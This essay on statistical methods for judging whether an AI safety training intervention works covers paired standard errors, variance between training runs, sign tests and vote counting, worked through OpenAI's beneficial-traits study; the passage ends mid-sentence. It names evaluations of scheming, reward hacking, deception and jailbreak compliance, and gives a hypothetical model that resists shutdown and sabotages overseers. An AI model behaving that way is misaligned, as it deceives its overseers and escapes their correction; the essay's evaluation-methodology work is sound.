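# Aggregating evidence that a safety training intervention works across many tasks

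## The problem and the results used as an example

A safety training intervention is a change that a developer makes to an AI model's training to make its behaviour safer or better aligned with what people want. The change may be a new batch of training examples, a different way of rewarding answers or a filter on the data. To learn whether it works, the developer compares a treated model, whose training includes the change, with a baseline, whose training is otherwise the same. The developer tests both models on a collection of tasks. Each task is one evaluation or benchmark, such as a few hundred requests for dangerous help, and yields one score per model.

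With N tasks the outcome is a table of N rows. If T_j is the treated model's score on task j and B_j the baseline's, and every scale runs so that higher is safer, the per-task effect is

d_j = T_j − B_j

In a typical table, most of these effects are positive, several are close to zero and a few are negative. It is hard to decide from them whether the intervention works, because each effect has its own uncertainty, the scores may be on different scales, two tasks may measure nearly the same thing, and someone chose which tasks to include.

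### How uncertain one row is

A task consists of items, which are single prompts or scenarios, and a model's score is usually the average over them. Suppose that a task has 400 items, that a grader marks each answer safe (1) or unsafe (0), and that the treated model scores 0.80 and the baseline 0.75. The effect is +0.05, or 5 points, a point being one hundredth of a scale from 0 to 1. (The task is invented, and the figures for it below are own calculations.)

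Another 400 items of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different effect. The standard error, which measures this variation, is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the value it would settle at with unlimited items. For scores of 0 and 1, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the average score and n is the number of items. The standard error is 2.0 points for the treated model and 2.2 for the baseline. If the two models had answered different items, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √(2.0² + 2.2²), or about 2.9 points.

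The two models answered the same items, though, so a paired comparison can take the difference between their scores on each item and average the differences. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates the advantage with school exams. If one student scores 60 per cent on last year's exam and another scores 50 per cent on this year's, last year's questions may have been easier, which could not explain the gap if both had sat the same exam. The paired standard error is √(SE_T² + SE_B² − 2r·SE_T·SE_B), where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across items. With r = 0.5, pairing reduces the standard error from 2.9 points to 2.1 and requires only that the item-level scores be kept.

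The formulas assume that the items are independent, but often they are not, because several questions may concern the same passage of text or one question may appear in ten languages. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, asks several questions about each passage, and Miller found that its standard error tripled once the calculation accounted for this grouping.

The null hypothesis is that the intervention has no effect on this task. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed gap of 5 points, assuming that the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation are true. Here it is 0.09 without pairing the items and 0.017 with pairing. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is no higher than a threshold fixed in advance, usually 0.05. At that threshold, this result is significant only if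 the analyst pairs the items.

A p-value of 0.017 does not mean there is a 1.7 per cent chance that the intervention did nothing. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress this in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. They also point out that a p-value depends on assumptions about how the result was chosen for presentation, so it may be small only because someone selected it for being small. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including people with substantial statistical training.

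A 95 per cent confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the invented task, it runs from 0.9 to 9.1 points with pairing and from −0.8 to 10.8 points without. If analysts repeatedly computed such intervals under sound assumptions, about 95 in 100 would contain the true effect. The 95 per cent refers to this long-run rate, not to the probability that this particular interval contains the true effect.

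Confidence intervals can change which of two models looks better. In Miller's hypothetical comparison on three benchmarks, one model leads on two, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, and trails on the third by 2.5. A count of wins favours it, but the intervals for both wins include zero. The interval for its loss, on a benchmark of 5,000 items, runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, so the only difference that chance does not easily explain favours the other model.

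### Answers, items and runs

A standard error covers only what the analyst lets vary. Wang separates the noise in a model's answers, which can differ each time it is given the same prompt, from the noise that comes from the choice of items. Asking each question many times and averaging the results reduces only the first kind. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model that solves half of them has to lead a rival by about 11 points before an unpaired comparison is significant. Pairing reduces the required lead to about 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

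Whether the choice of questions should count as noise depends on what we want to measure. In *New Report* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider, and two models may differ significantly on benchmark accuracy but not on generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is nearly always the one that matters for safety, because users' prompts are not limited to those in the benchmark.

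Training also introduces chance variation, which more items or more answers will not reveal. A run is one complete training of a model from one random seed, the number that fixes arbitrary choices such as the order of the data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained small open models further on ordinary instructions, five times each, changing only the seed. They gave every version the same 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, the share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Randomness in the answers may account for part of that gap, but a single run would not have shown the spread.

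### Prior and posterior

P-values and confidence intervals belong to frequentist statistics, in which probabilities describe what would happen over many repetitions. Bayesian methods attach probabilities to the effect itself, at the price of a starting assumption. The prior is a distribution that states how plausible each size of effect is before the data come in, and the posterior is the same distribution after the data have revised it. As van Doorn, van den Bergh and colleagues (2020), in *The JASP guidelines for conducting and reporting a Bayesian analysis*, describe the revision, values that predicted the data well gain plausibility and values that predicted them badly lose it:

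posterior ∝ prior × probability of the data given the effect

An analyst of the invented task might start with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Combining this prior with the paired estimate gives a posterior centred on 4.3 points and a probability of about 99 per cent that the effect is positive. The 95 per cent credible interval, which holds 95 per cent of the posterior, runs from 0.5 to 8.0 points. A more sceptical analyst, with a narrower prior around zero, would estimate a smaller effect from the same data.

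### OpenAI's study of beneficial traits

In June 2026 OpenAI published *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a study of the kind described at the start, with an unusually long table. It tested whether rewarding good behaviour in some situations makes a model behave better in quite different ones. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader gives each one a score as its reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

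Jagadeesh and colleagues had a language model write realistic conversations, each testing one of fifteen "beneficial traits" in one of twelve domains, such as health, law or engineering. The traits include truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown). Each conversation has its own grading criteria. In one published example, a user drafting a post about turmeric for Crohn's disease cannot find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. A good answer plainly retracts the claim and offers only information the user can check.

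The intervention replaced 5 per cent of a standard reinforcement-learning mix with these conversations. The baseline began from the same starting point and received the same amount of computation, all of it on the standard mix. This compute-matching matters, since otherwise extra training alone might explain a gain. On new conversations of the kind used in training, covering seven of the traits, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. A rise there was to be expected, and the more interesting test was a set of 53 public and internal evaluations outside the training distribution. Their formats, subjects and graders differ from those of the training conversations, and they cover deception, scheming, reward hacking, health advice and more. (Scheming is the covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend; reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.)

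The treated model did better on 44 of the 53 tasks, and the mean gain was 9.1 points. Jagadeesh and colleagues counted 30 significant gains and 3 significant regressions after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives when researchers run many tests. They also ran control experiments with other rewards and narrower training data to rule out competing explanations.

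The remaining 20 tasks show no significant difference in either direction, and 14 of them are among the 44 wins (own calculation). In their blog post about the study, Jagadeesh and colleagues write that the change in behaviour seemed to have "transferred across 44 independently constructed measures". This figure includes all 14 as successes, although chance could account for any one of them.

The error bars in the paper's figures are standard errors over samples. The paper compares one treated model with one baseline, so the bars don't reflect how much the scores might change if OpenAI trained either model again. A significant gain is therefore good evidence that these two models differ on that task, but weaker evidence that the beneficial-trait data caused the difference, because two runs of an identical recipe would differ too. The nine-point gap that Fraser and colleagues found is about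 as large as OpenAI's mean gain. That gap was the worst case for a one-billion-parameter model on a single benchmark, so it is a poor guide to how much OpenAI's scores would vary between runs, but it does show that such variation need not be small.

### Thirteen effects

Testing aggregation methods requires per-task results, and the paper's longest list of them comes from a check on refusals. The treated model refused 23.9 per cent of the items in the alignment evaluations, against 13.2 per cent for the baseline. A model that refuses often can score well on many safety tests without having become more honest or more careful, so Jagadeesh and colleagues rescored 20 tasks using only the items that neither model refused. The treated model still scored higher on 19 of the 20, with a mean gain of 11.0 points and a median of 9.0, and 14 of the gains were individually significant.

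Seven of those 20 tasks are the trait evaluations, which test the very behaviour that the training rewarded. Their effects average 19.9 points (own calculation). Without them, 13 remain:

| Task | Baseline | Treated | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.858 | 0.881 | +0.023 |
| Unnecessary clarification | 0.260 | 0.352 | +0.091 |
| Impossible coding reward hacking | 0.145 | 0.364 | +0.218 |
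| Model spec compliance | 0.792 | 0.808 | +0.016 |
| Chain-of-thought deception | 0.613 | 0.610 | −0.003 |
| Multimodal deception | 0.617 | 0.629 | +0.011 |
| HealthBench internal | 0.375 | 0.394 | +0.018 |
| Medical question-answering | 0.338 | 0.417 | +0.078 |
| Mental health | 0.469 | 0.523 | +0.054 |
| Mental health disallowed behaviour | 0.388 | 0.478 | +0.089 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.874 | 1.000 | +0.126 |
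| Anti-scheming | 0.549 | 0.551 | +0.002 |
| Deceptive tool use | 0.050 | 0.122 | +0.072 |

A higher score is safer in every row, including rows named after a fault, so +0.218 on reward hacking means less reward hacking. Some effects differ by 0.001 from the gap between the two printed scores because of rounding. The Model Spec is OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The anti-scheming and deceptive tool use tasks both come from an earlier study by Bronson Schoen and colleagues.

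The 13 effects are a selected subset, taken from a list drawn up to answer a question about refusals, and the filter removed far more items from some tasks than from others. On emotional reliance, the treated model refused 40 per cent of the time and the baseline 7 per cent. With all items included, the score on that task rose from 0.825 to 1.000, a larger gain than the one in the table. The list also omits standard errors for the effects. The 13 numbers are good for demonstrating methods but not for reassessing the study, which rests on 53 tasks and on item-level data that OpenAI holds.

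The table could be summed up by the number of tasks on which the treated model does better (12 of 13), the mean effect (6.1 points) or the median effect (5.4 points) (own calculations). All three figures are correct. The 12 tasks include anti-scheming, where the gain is a fifth of a point. The impossible coding task alone accounts for more than a quarter of the total used to calculate the mean. The median is the mental health effect, the seventh largest of the thirteen, and it would not change if every larger gain doubled. Is each figure evidence that these two models differ on these 13 tasks, that the same training would help again in a fresh run, or that it would help on a task nobody has written yet?

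## What the claim "it works" is a claim about

A developer who reports that an intervention works may mean any of four things. These meanings differ in their estimand, the quantity a study sets out to estimate, and therefore in how many sources of random variation an analyst has to account for.

The narrowest claim is that one treated checkpoint (a saved version of a model) behaves more safely than one baseline checkpoint on the listed tasks. Its estimand is the average gap between the two with unlimited items and answers, so chance enters only through the items and answers. A wider claim is that the training method helps on these tasks. Its estimand is the average gap over all the pairs of models that the two training recipes could produce, so chance in training also matters, because any one pair may be a lucky one. An even wider claim is that the method helps on tasks of this kind, including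 tasks nobody has written yet, which adds chance in the choice of tasks. A different kind of claim is that the method doesn't reduce safety on any task. Its estimand is the smallest per-task effect rather than an average, so a large gain on one task cannot make up for a loss on another.

A company that is about to release the treated model needs only a claim about that checkpoint, but a laboratory that wants to use the same data in its next model needs a claim about the method. Significance tests often support only the first kind of claim. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned open models on their own reworked answers to sensitive requests. Its tests of the fine-tuned models compare outcomes prompt by prompt, and nearly all give p-values below 0.001, which is strong evidence, but only about those checkpoints.

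### A fixed list of tasks or a sample of them

NIST's distinction between a fixed list of questions and the wider universe of similar questions also applies to whole tasks. Wang gives examples in which only the fixed list matters, such as a driving theory test with published questions. Similarly, a developer may have to pass 53 named evaluations before a release, and for that purpose the choice of tasks is not a source of error. But most people who read a table of safety results treat its tasks as representing other situations in which a model might deceive someone or give bad medical advice.

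Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, calculated how many training seeds the wider claim requires in a small setting. Two kinds of agent, one with memory and one without, learned to find a red ball in a grid world that they could see only in part. Reveron-Fonseca trained each kind with 30 seeds and tested every agent on the same 64 maps, which correspond to tasks here. The success rate was about 25 points higher for the agents with memory. Measuring that gap to within 5 points would take 21 seeds for those 64 maps but 178 for maps in general, because the gap varies from map to map and further training doesn't reduce that variation. Measuring the memory-free agents' success rate alone that precisely for maps in general would require more maps, however many seeds were used.

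"Tasks of this kind" is also less precise than it sounds. OpenAI's 53 evaluations are not a random sample of all alignment evaluations, so an interval for the wider claim describes an imagined sampling process. The interval is reliable only to the extent that the tasks in the table resemble the ones the reader has in mind.

### Splitting the variance

Suppose that a developer repeats the whole comparison R times, training a fresh treated model and a fresh baseline each time, and tests every pair on the same N tasks. For this calculation, "run r" means the r-th such pair. The effect on task i in run r is then

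d_ir = μ + a_i + b_r + c_ir + e_ir

with these terms:

- μ is the average effect over all tasks of the kind and all possible runs.
- a_i is the distance between task i's own long-run effect and μ. If the training does more against reward hacking than against scheming every time, that difference belongs here. The standard deviation of a_i is τ, the between-task spread.
- b_r is luck in run r that moves every task together, for instance because this treated model happened to come out more cautious in general. Its standard deviation is σ_b.
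- c_ir is luck in run r that affects task i alone, with standard deviation σ_c.
- e_ir is measurement error, which other items or other answers would have changed, with standard deviation σ_e.

The last four terms average zero, and the model treats them as independent. Averaging all N × R effects gives

d̄ = μ + (1/N)Σa_i + (1/R)Σb_r + (1/NR)ΣΣc_ir + (1/NR)ΣΣe_ir

Each b_r occurs N times in the total, once per task, so dividing by NR leaves an average over R quantities and not over NR. The average of k independent quantities with variance σ² has variance σ²/k, and therefore

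Var(d̄) = τ²/N + σ_b²/R + σ_c²/(NR) + σ_e²/(NR)

The term σ_b²/R does not depend on N, the number of tasks. As N grows without limit, the other three terms vanish and the variance approaches σ_b²/R, which only further training can reduce. Similarly, further training does not reduce τ²/N, which is why Reveron-Fonseca needed more maps.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found a parallel result for leaderboards of AI agents. The analysis compares scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and turns its outputs into actions, instead of repeated training runs. Rankings of fixed pairs of model and scaffold were highly reliable, at 0.94 to 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Rankings of the underlying models from the same data had a reliability of 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark, because a model may rank high due to a scaffold that suits it. Even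 an unlimited supply of similar problems would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about 0.10. Using more benchmarks did help with ranking models across varied work. With the same total number of problems, the projected reliability was 0.44 for one benchmark and 0.75 for nine.

Each claim keeps a different part of the formula:

| Claim | Estimand | Variance of its estimate |
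|---|---|---|
| These checkpoints differ on these tasks | μ plus the average a_i, b_r and c_ir that actually occurred | σ_e²/(NR) |
| The method helps on these tasks | μ plus the average a_i | σ_b²/R + (σ_c² + σ_e²)/(NR) |
| The method helps on tasks of this kind | μ | τ²/N + σ_b²/R + (σ_c² + σ_e²)/(NR) |
| The method makes no task worse | the smallest μ + a_i | (σ_b² + σ_c² + σ_e²)/R for each task separately |

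Three complications matter in practice. If some tasks measure nearly the same thing, their a_i are correlated and τ²/N is too small. If every run uses the same items, the error from the choice of items is the same in each run, so increasing N reduces it but increasing R does not. If a developer retrains only the treated model and compares every copy with a single baseline, the baseline's random error enters all R differences, and adding runs does not reduce it.

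### Fifty tasks once, or ten tasks five times

Take τ = 6 points, σ_b = 4, σ_c = 3 and σ_e = 2. (These numbers are invented, and the results are own calculations.) One developer tests a single pair of models on 50 tasks. Another trains five pairs and tests them on 10 tasks. Both end up with 50 effects, but their standard errors, in points, are very different:

| Claim | 50 tasks, one run | 10 tasks, five runs |
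|---|---|---|
| These checkpoints, these tasks | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The method, these tasks | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| The method, tasks of this kind | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| The method, one given task | 5.4 | 2.4 |

With 50 tasks of this kind and one run, the variance is 36/50 + 16 + 9/50 + 4/50 = 16.98, of which 16 comes from the single run. Unlimited tasks would lower the standard error from 4.1 points to 4.0, whereas training a second pair and keeping the 50 tasks would lower it to 3.0.

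Worse, the developer with one run cannot see the problem in the table. Run luck that lifts every row by the same amount adds nothing to the spread between rows. That spread comes only from the other terms, and its standard deviation is √(36 + 9 + 4), or 7 points. An analyst who divides 7 by √50 arrives at a standard error of 1.0, about a quarter of the right figure. If the mean gain were 6 points, this analyst would report an interval from 4.1 to 7.9, when an honest interval for the method would run from −2.1 to 14.1. With ten tasks and five runs, the interval would be 0.8 to 11.2. (These intervals treat the four standard deviations as known. Anyone who has to estimate σ_b from five runs needs a wider one.)

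The advantage of repeating the training depends on how large σ_b is. If it were 1 point instead of 4, the design with 50 tasks would be more precise, with a standard error of 1.4 against 2.0. The two designs are equally precise when σ_b is about a third of τ, here 1.9 points.

The invented numbers also show how much the last two claims can differ. If the true effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 6 points and a between-task spread of 6, 16 per cent of them are below zero. The method would help on average but do harm on about eight tasks in 50.

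### How much identical trainings differ

The size of the run-to-run variation is therefore crucial, but the published evidence on it comes mostly from models well below the frontier. The nine-point gap between seeds that Fraser and colleagues found was the largest across four combinations of base model and training data. Ordinary fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in all four, so the direction of the effect was the same across seeds even though its size varied. The answers to smaller questions depended more on the seed. Raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, increased the smaller model's average harmfulness, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one seed could have concluded otherwise.

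Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, ran the largest of these experiments, on 150 models of a billion parameters each. They pretrained three base models on each of 25 data recipes, then gave every base model the same safety training with two different seeds. Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts (harmful requests written to get past a model's safeguards) 20 times. The recipe accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in how often models complied, the pretraining run for 32 per cent and the safety training seed for 19 per cent. The intervals around these shares are wide, from 12 to 70 per cent for the recipe.

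Comparing two data recipes is the same kind of problem as comparing a treated model with a baseline. When Chang and colleagues used one model per recipe, 23.4 per cent of comparisons ranked the two recipes in the opposite order from the six-model averages. A single model's score estimated its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the differences between recipes. Averaging over three base models reduced the standard error to 1.99 points, as dividing by √3 predicts. More prompts would not have reduced this error, since the scores already averaged over thousands of them.

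Their experiment also bears on c_ir, luck confined to particular tests. Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.98 between their profiles. The correlation was 0.81 for two runs on the same data, hardly more than the 0.78 for models with different data. When two models came from separate runs of the same recipe, the same attack template out of 91 was the most effective on both in only 27 per cent of pairs. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this, because small differences in how the hardware carries out the arithmetic also change the model. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, the new model resembled the original only slightly more than a run with a new seed did.

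Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, measured reasoning accuracy in Greek, not safety, but they used a larger model, with about 35 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it three times, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They put the test's sampling error at plus or minus 3.4 points and judged the variation between trainings to be roughly twice as large. The ratio is rough because it compares a range of 7.7 points with a margin of error. The true spread is also very uncertain after only three runs, with an estimated standard deviation of 4.4 points and a 95 per cent interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Still, the repeated runs overturned five conclusions they had already written down, because each rested on a difference smaller than the gap between seeds.

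In the low-scoring run, the logic score fell from about 55 to 36, and the model failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41 per cent of questions, compared with 3 and 10 per cent in the other two runs. The decline wasn't general, because the model reasoned in Greek as consistently in this run as in the other two. Run-to-run variation therefore depends on what the evaluation measures, and it can be very small. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), a study of training on competition mathematics, reports variation of 0.3 points over three training runs, no more than the noise from evaluating one model repeatedly.

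Most of these measurements cannot distinguish b_r from c_ir, and the difference matters for a table of 53 tasks. If a spread of 4.4 points were independent across tasks, it would shrink to 0.6 in an average over all 53 (own calculation), and repeating the training would hardly be worth the money. If the luck were common to all the tasks, the average would keep the whole 4.4. Chang and colleagues' result shows luck common to thousands of prompts, but all of those prompts test refusal under attack. The best reason to expect shared luck across a wider range of behaviour is the hypothesis behind OpenAI's own study, in which Jagadeesh and colleagues propose that a model's broad traits drive its behaviour on many evaluations. If they are right, a model that happens to come out of training slightly more honest will score better on many tasks at once.

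### When repeated training costs too much

The usual objection is that nobody has the resources to train a frontier model five times. In *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) note that fitting a large model once can take many weeks, and call repeating it computationally prohibitive. Chang and colleagues cite a project in which each run of a seven-billion-parameter model took about 15,000 GPU hours. Even repeated fine-tuning can take too many resources. Kirouane and Petrocheilos, working with a standard deviation of 4.4 points, calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per arm to detect their largest effect, of 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points, both more than they could run.

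The objection explains why studies have one run, but leaving an error unmeasured does not make it small. The objection also assumes that each repeat requires a whole training run, when much less may be enough. Because OpenAI's two models share a starting point, repeating the comparison means repeating only the reinforcement learning. The shared starting point removes much of the pretraining luck from the difference between the models, but it does not show whether the intervention would help as much from another starting point, so the claim is only about the method applied to this base model. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the seed of the safety training accounted for a little over a third of the variance between models with the same data recipe (own calculation), so repeating only that final stage would have missed the rest.

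Training small-scale replicas is another way to estimate σ_b. Ten trainings of a small model may cost less than one of a large model, and ten runs give a much more precise estimate of a standard deviation than three. If Kirouane and Petrocheilos had found the same standard deviation of 4.4 points in ten runs, their interval would have been 3.0 to 8.0 (own calculation). The developer can then put the small model's σ_b into the variance formula for the large one, though there is little evidence on whether this is valid. Chang and colleagues saw much the same disagreement between pretraining runs at 150 million, 300 million and one billion parameters, but frontier models are far larger.

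*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes substituting the variation in score among the last few checkpoints of a single run, which takes even less compute because it needs no extra training. But those checkpoints share almost their entire history, including any chance effects from early in the run, so a developer should check on small models that the substitute tracks the variation between runs before relying on it.

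Related experiments can partly substitute for repeated training runs. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a further model on beneficial-trait conversations about health alone, and it beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with a mean gain of 11.3 points. The data differ from those of the main experiment, so this is not a repeat, but a lucky treated model is a less convincing explanation when two of them do well. An unlucky baseline could still have made both look better. If the same baseline was used throughout, it should also have made their control model, trained with a generic reward for helpfulness, look better. That model showed no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations. These comparisons make it less likely that luck explains the whole gain, but they don't provide an estimate of σ_b, so they can't give an interval for the method's effect.

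A developer can also keep the single run and make the narrower claim. Longjohn and colleagues resample test items and treat the trained models as fixed, which they consider reasonable when the question is how particular models will perform once deployed. For OpenAI's study, the narrower claim would be that this treated model scores better than this baseline on most of the 53 tasks.

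## When winning on most tasks is evidence

A claim that one model does better than another on most tasks rests on the win count, W, which is the number of tasks on which the treated model scores better than the baseline. W is 44 of 53 in OpenAI's main comparison and 12 of 13 in the list of effects from the check on refusals. Counting wins requires knowing only which end of each scale is safer, which is an advantage when scores are not commensurable, that is, when equal differences on two scales don't mean the same thing. For example, we can see which model did better on a medical rubric and on a coding test without having to decide whether 5 points on one are worth 5 points on the other.

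### The sign test

The sign test compares the win count with the results of tossing a coin. If the intervention makes no difference, the treated model should win each task with probability one half. The probability of w or more wins in N tasks is then

P(W ≥ w) = [C(N, w) + C(N, w + 1) + … + C(N, N)] / 2^N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick which k of the N tasks are wins. With 13 tasks there are 2^13 = 8,192 equally likely patterns of wins and losses. Thirteen of them contain exactly one loss and one contains none, so the probability of at least 12 wins is 14/8,192, or 0.0017. Since the training could also have made the model worse, analysts normally use a two-sided test, which includes equally lopsided results in the other direction and doubles the p-value to 0.003. For 44 of 53, the two-sided p-value is about one in a million (own calculations). Both figures assume that the tasks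 are independent.

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) gives a table of the wins needed for significance at the 0.05 level, including 10 of 13 and 15 of 20. The table is labelled "two-tailed", but several entries fit only a one-sided test. The exact two-sided p-value for 10 of 13 is 0.092, so a two-sided test needs 11 wins. For 15 of 20 it is 0.041, so 15 wins are enough under either test. In a two-sided test with 53 tasks, the treated model needs 35 wins, and with five tasks even winning all of them is not enough (own calculations).

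A sign test needs a rule for ties. Because a tie supports the null hypothesis, Demšar splits ties evenly between the two models, ignoring one if their number is odd. Lacoste, Larochelle and colleagues (2014), in *Sequential Model-Based Ensemble Optimization*, drop them. The choice can determine whether a result is significant at the 0.05 level. In Demšar's worked example, one version of a decision-tree program beats another on 10 data sets, loses on 2 and ties on 2. Splitting the ties gives 11 wins of 14 and a p-value of 0.057, while dropping them gives 10 of 12 and 0.039 (own calculations). Ties also depend on rounding. If OpenAI had printed its scores to two decimals instead of three, the 13 tasks would show 11 wins, 2 ties and no losses. An analyst should therefore choose the rule and the number of decimals before looking at the results.

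### From a count to "it works"

The argument from a high win count to a working intervention has four premises:

- Without an effect, each task is as likely to go one way as the other.
- The outcomes on different tasks are independent.
- Nobody picked the tasks after seeing the results.
- A win counts the same whatever its size.

The p-value is valid only if the first three conditions hold. The last determines whether a valid p-value supports the conclusion that the model is safer.

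A treated model can be more likely than not to beat the baseline on each task for reasons unrelated to the behaviour the training was meant to improve. One such reason is a greater tendency to refuse, which led OpenAI to rescore 20 tasks. A more general check is to count the wins of a control model, such as the one OpenAI trained on the same conversations with a generic reward for helpfulness. If such a control beat the baseline on three quarters of the tasks, the treated model's share of wins would have to be compared with three quarters, not one half.

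Luck in training can have the same effect. The invented figures used earlier for the variance formula had a standard deviation of 4 points for luck shared by all tasks, 3 for luck confined to one task and 2 for measurement error. With those figures, if the method did nothing but shared luck favoured the treated model by one standard deviation, that model would win each task with probability 0.87, or about 46 tasks of 53. Over many repetitions, with shared luck varying each time, the useless method would win at least 44 tasks about one time in five (own calculations). The one-in-a-million figure for OpenAI's study does not allow for this kind of luck.

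Counting wins also overstates the evidence when the tasks are not independent. If a developer entered each of the 13 tasks twice, the result would be 24 wins out of 26, and the p-value would fall from 0.003 to 0.00001 without any new information (own calculation). Tasks that are similar but not identical inflate the evidence less than exact copies do.

Choosing tasks after seeing the results can produce almost any count. Suppose an intervention with no effect wins on 12 tasks and loses on 13. A developer who then excludes 12 of the losses as badly designed tasks can report 12 wins out of 13.

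When the premise about size fails, the p-value can still be correct but misleading. Suppose the treated model wins on 50 tasks by 0.2 points each and loses on three by 30 points each, and those three test whether it helps with weapons, resists shutdown and sabotages its overseers. The sign test gives a p-value below one in a hundred billion. The treated model does score higher on more tasks, but the mean effect is −1.5 points (own calculations), and few people would call the model safer.

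OpenAI's results contain a milder case. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that the treated model won 14 of the 16 evaluations that use data from real user traffic, with a mean gain of 3.6 points. It won 30 of the other 37, with a mean gain of about 11.5 points (own calculation). The model won a slightly higher share of the evaluations on real traffic (88 per cent against 81), although its mean gain there was less than a third as large.

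Near the top of a scale, even the direction of the difference is unreliable. Both programs in Demšar's example score a perfect 1.000 on a data set about mushrooms, so that data set cannot show which program is better. When scores are just below perfect, chance decides many of the wins. Suppose that a baseline fails on average 4 of 400 safety items and that the intervention reduces this to 2. Halving the rate of a dangerous failure may matter more than any other result in the table, yet the treated model would tie or lose on that task about 27 per cent of the time if the two models' failures are independent (own calculation). OpenAI's treated model scored a perfect 1.000 on emotional reliance, so if it became the baseline for another study with the same items, the next intervention could only tie or lose there.

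### Counting only significant wins

Demšar argues against counting only the statistically significant wins. The usual reason for doing so is to exclude random wins, but he says a significance test can't separate random differences from real ones. Demšar surveyed papers from five years of a leading machine-learning conference and found that, depending on the year, between 4 and 16 per cent of those comparing classifiers counted wins this way.

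Demšar gives the example of two algorithms compared on 1,000 data sets. Algorithm A is better on every one, but never significantly, so a count of significant wins would be zero. Chance could explain any single win, but if the algorithms were equally good and the data sets independent, the probability of A winning on all 1,000 would be about 1 in 10^301 (own calculation).

Researchers who combine the results of many studies (meta-analysis) call this method vote counting. In the conventional version, described in *Vote-Counting Procedures In Meta-Analysis*, the reviewer sorts studies into significant positive, significant negative and nonsignificant results, and the largest category wins. The method has a poor reputation, largely because significance depends on sample size as well as effect size. Coryn and Hobson (2013), in *Vote Counting, The Sign Test, Power, Publication Bias, and Outliers*,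 note that even a substantial effect will not be significant unless the sample is large enough.

Larry Hedges and Ingram Olkin showed in 1980 that adding studies can make vote counting worse. Power is the probability that a study finds a significant result when the effect is real. When power is low, vote counting fails to detect a true effect as the number of studies goes to infinity (summarized in Viechtbauer, 2016). As studies accumulate, the share with significant positive results approaches the power. If the power is below one half and significant negative results are rare, nonsignificant results eventually form the largest category, and the reviewer becomes increasingly likely to conclude wrongly that there is no effect.

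The task invented at the start, with a true gain of 5 points and 400 items, has a power of about 67 per cent when the analyst pairs the items. With 100 items the power falls to 22 per cent. If every task in a table were of this smaller kind, vote counting would detect the gain 8 per cent of the time with five tasks, 1 per cent with 13 and practically never with 53. A plain win is much more likely than a significant one, at 88 per cent per task. The sign test would therefore detect the same gain 82 per cent of the time with 13 tasks and almost always with 53. (These are own calculations and assume independent tasks.)

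Vote counting can also find an effect where there is probably none. *Why vote-counting is bad*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes two small hypothetical studies with large, significant effects and a bigger one with an effect close to zero. The vote is two to one in favour, although 50 people took part in the two small studies and 550 in the large one. Plain win counts share this weakness, because a task with 40 items counts as much as one with 4,000.

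In OpenAI's study, the two ways of counting happen to agree. The 30 significant gains outnumber the 20 nonsignificant results and the 3 significant regressions, so the vote count favors the training. A sign test on the 33 significant results alone gives a p-value of 1.4 in a million, compared with 1.2 in a million for all 53 (own calculations). The number of significant gains shows how many tasks improved clearly when each is considered alone. It shouldn't replace the win count, and the 20 nonsignificant results don't show that the training had no effect on those tasks.

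### Giving each win a probability

The sign test counts a lead of 0.2 points as a full win, while a count of significant wins may leave out a lead of 5 points. *Bayesian Comparison of Machine Learning Algorithms on Single and Multiple Datasets* (Lacoste, Laviolette and Marchand, 2012) proposed an alternative, the Poisson binomial test, in which each task contributes according to the probability that the win is real.

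Corani and Benavoli (2015), in *A Bayesian approach for comparing cross-validated algorithms on multiple data sets*, set out the procedure in a version of their own. The analyst first calculates, for each task i, the posterior probability p_i that the treated model is truly better on that task. Each task then becomes the toss of a biased coin that lands on "win" with probability p_i. If X is the number of true wins, its distribution is

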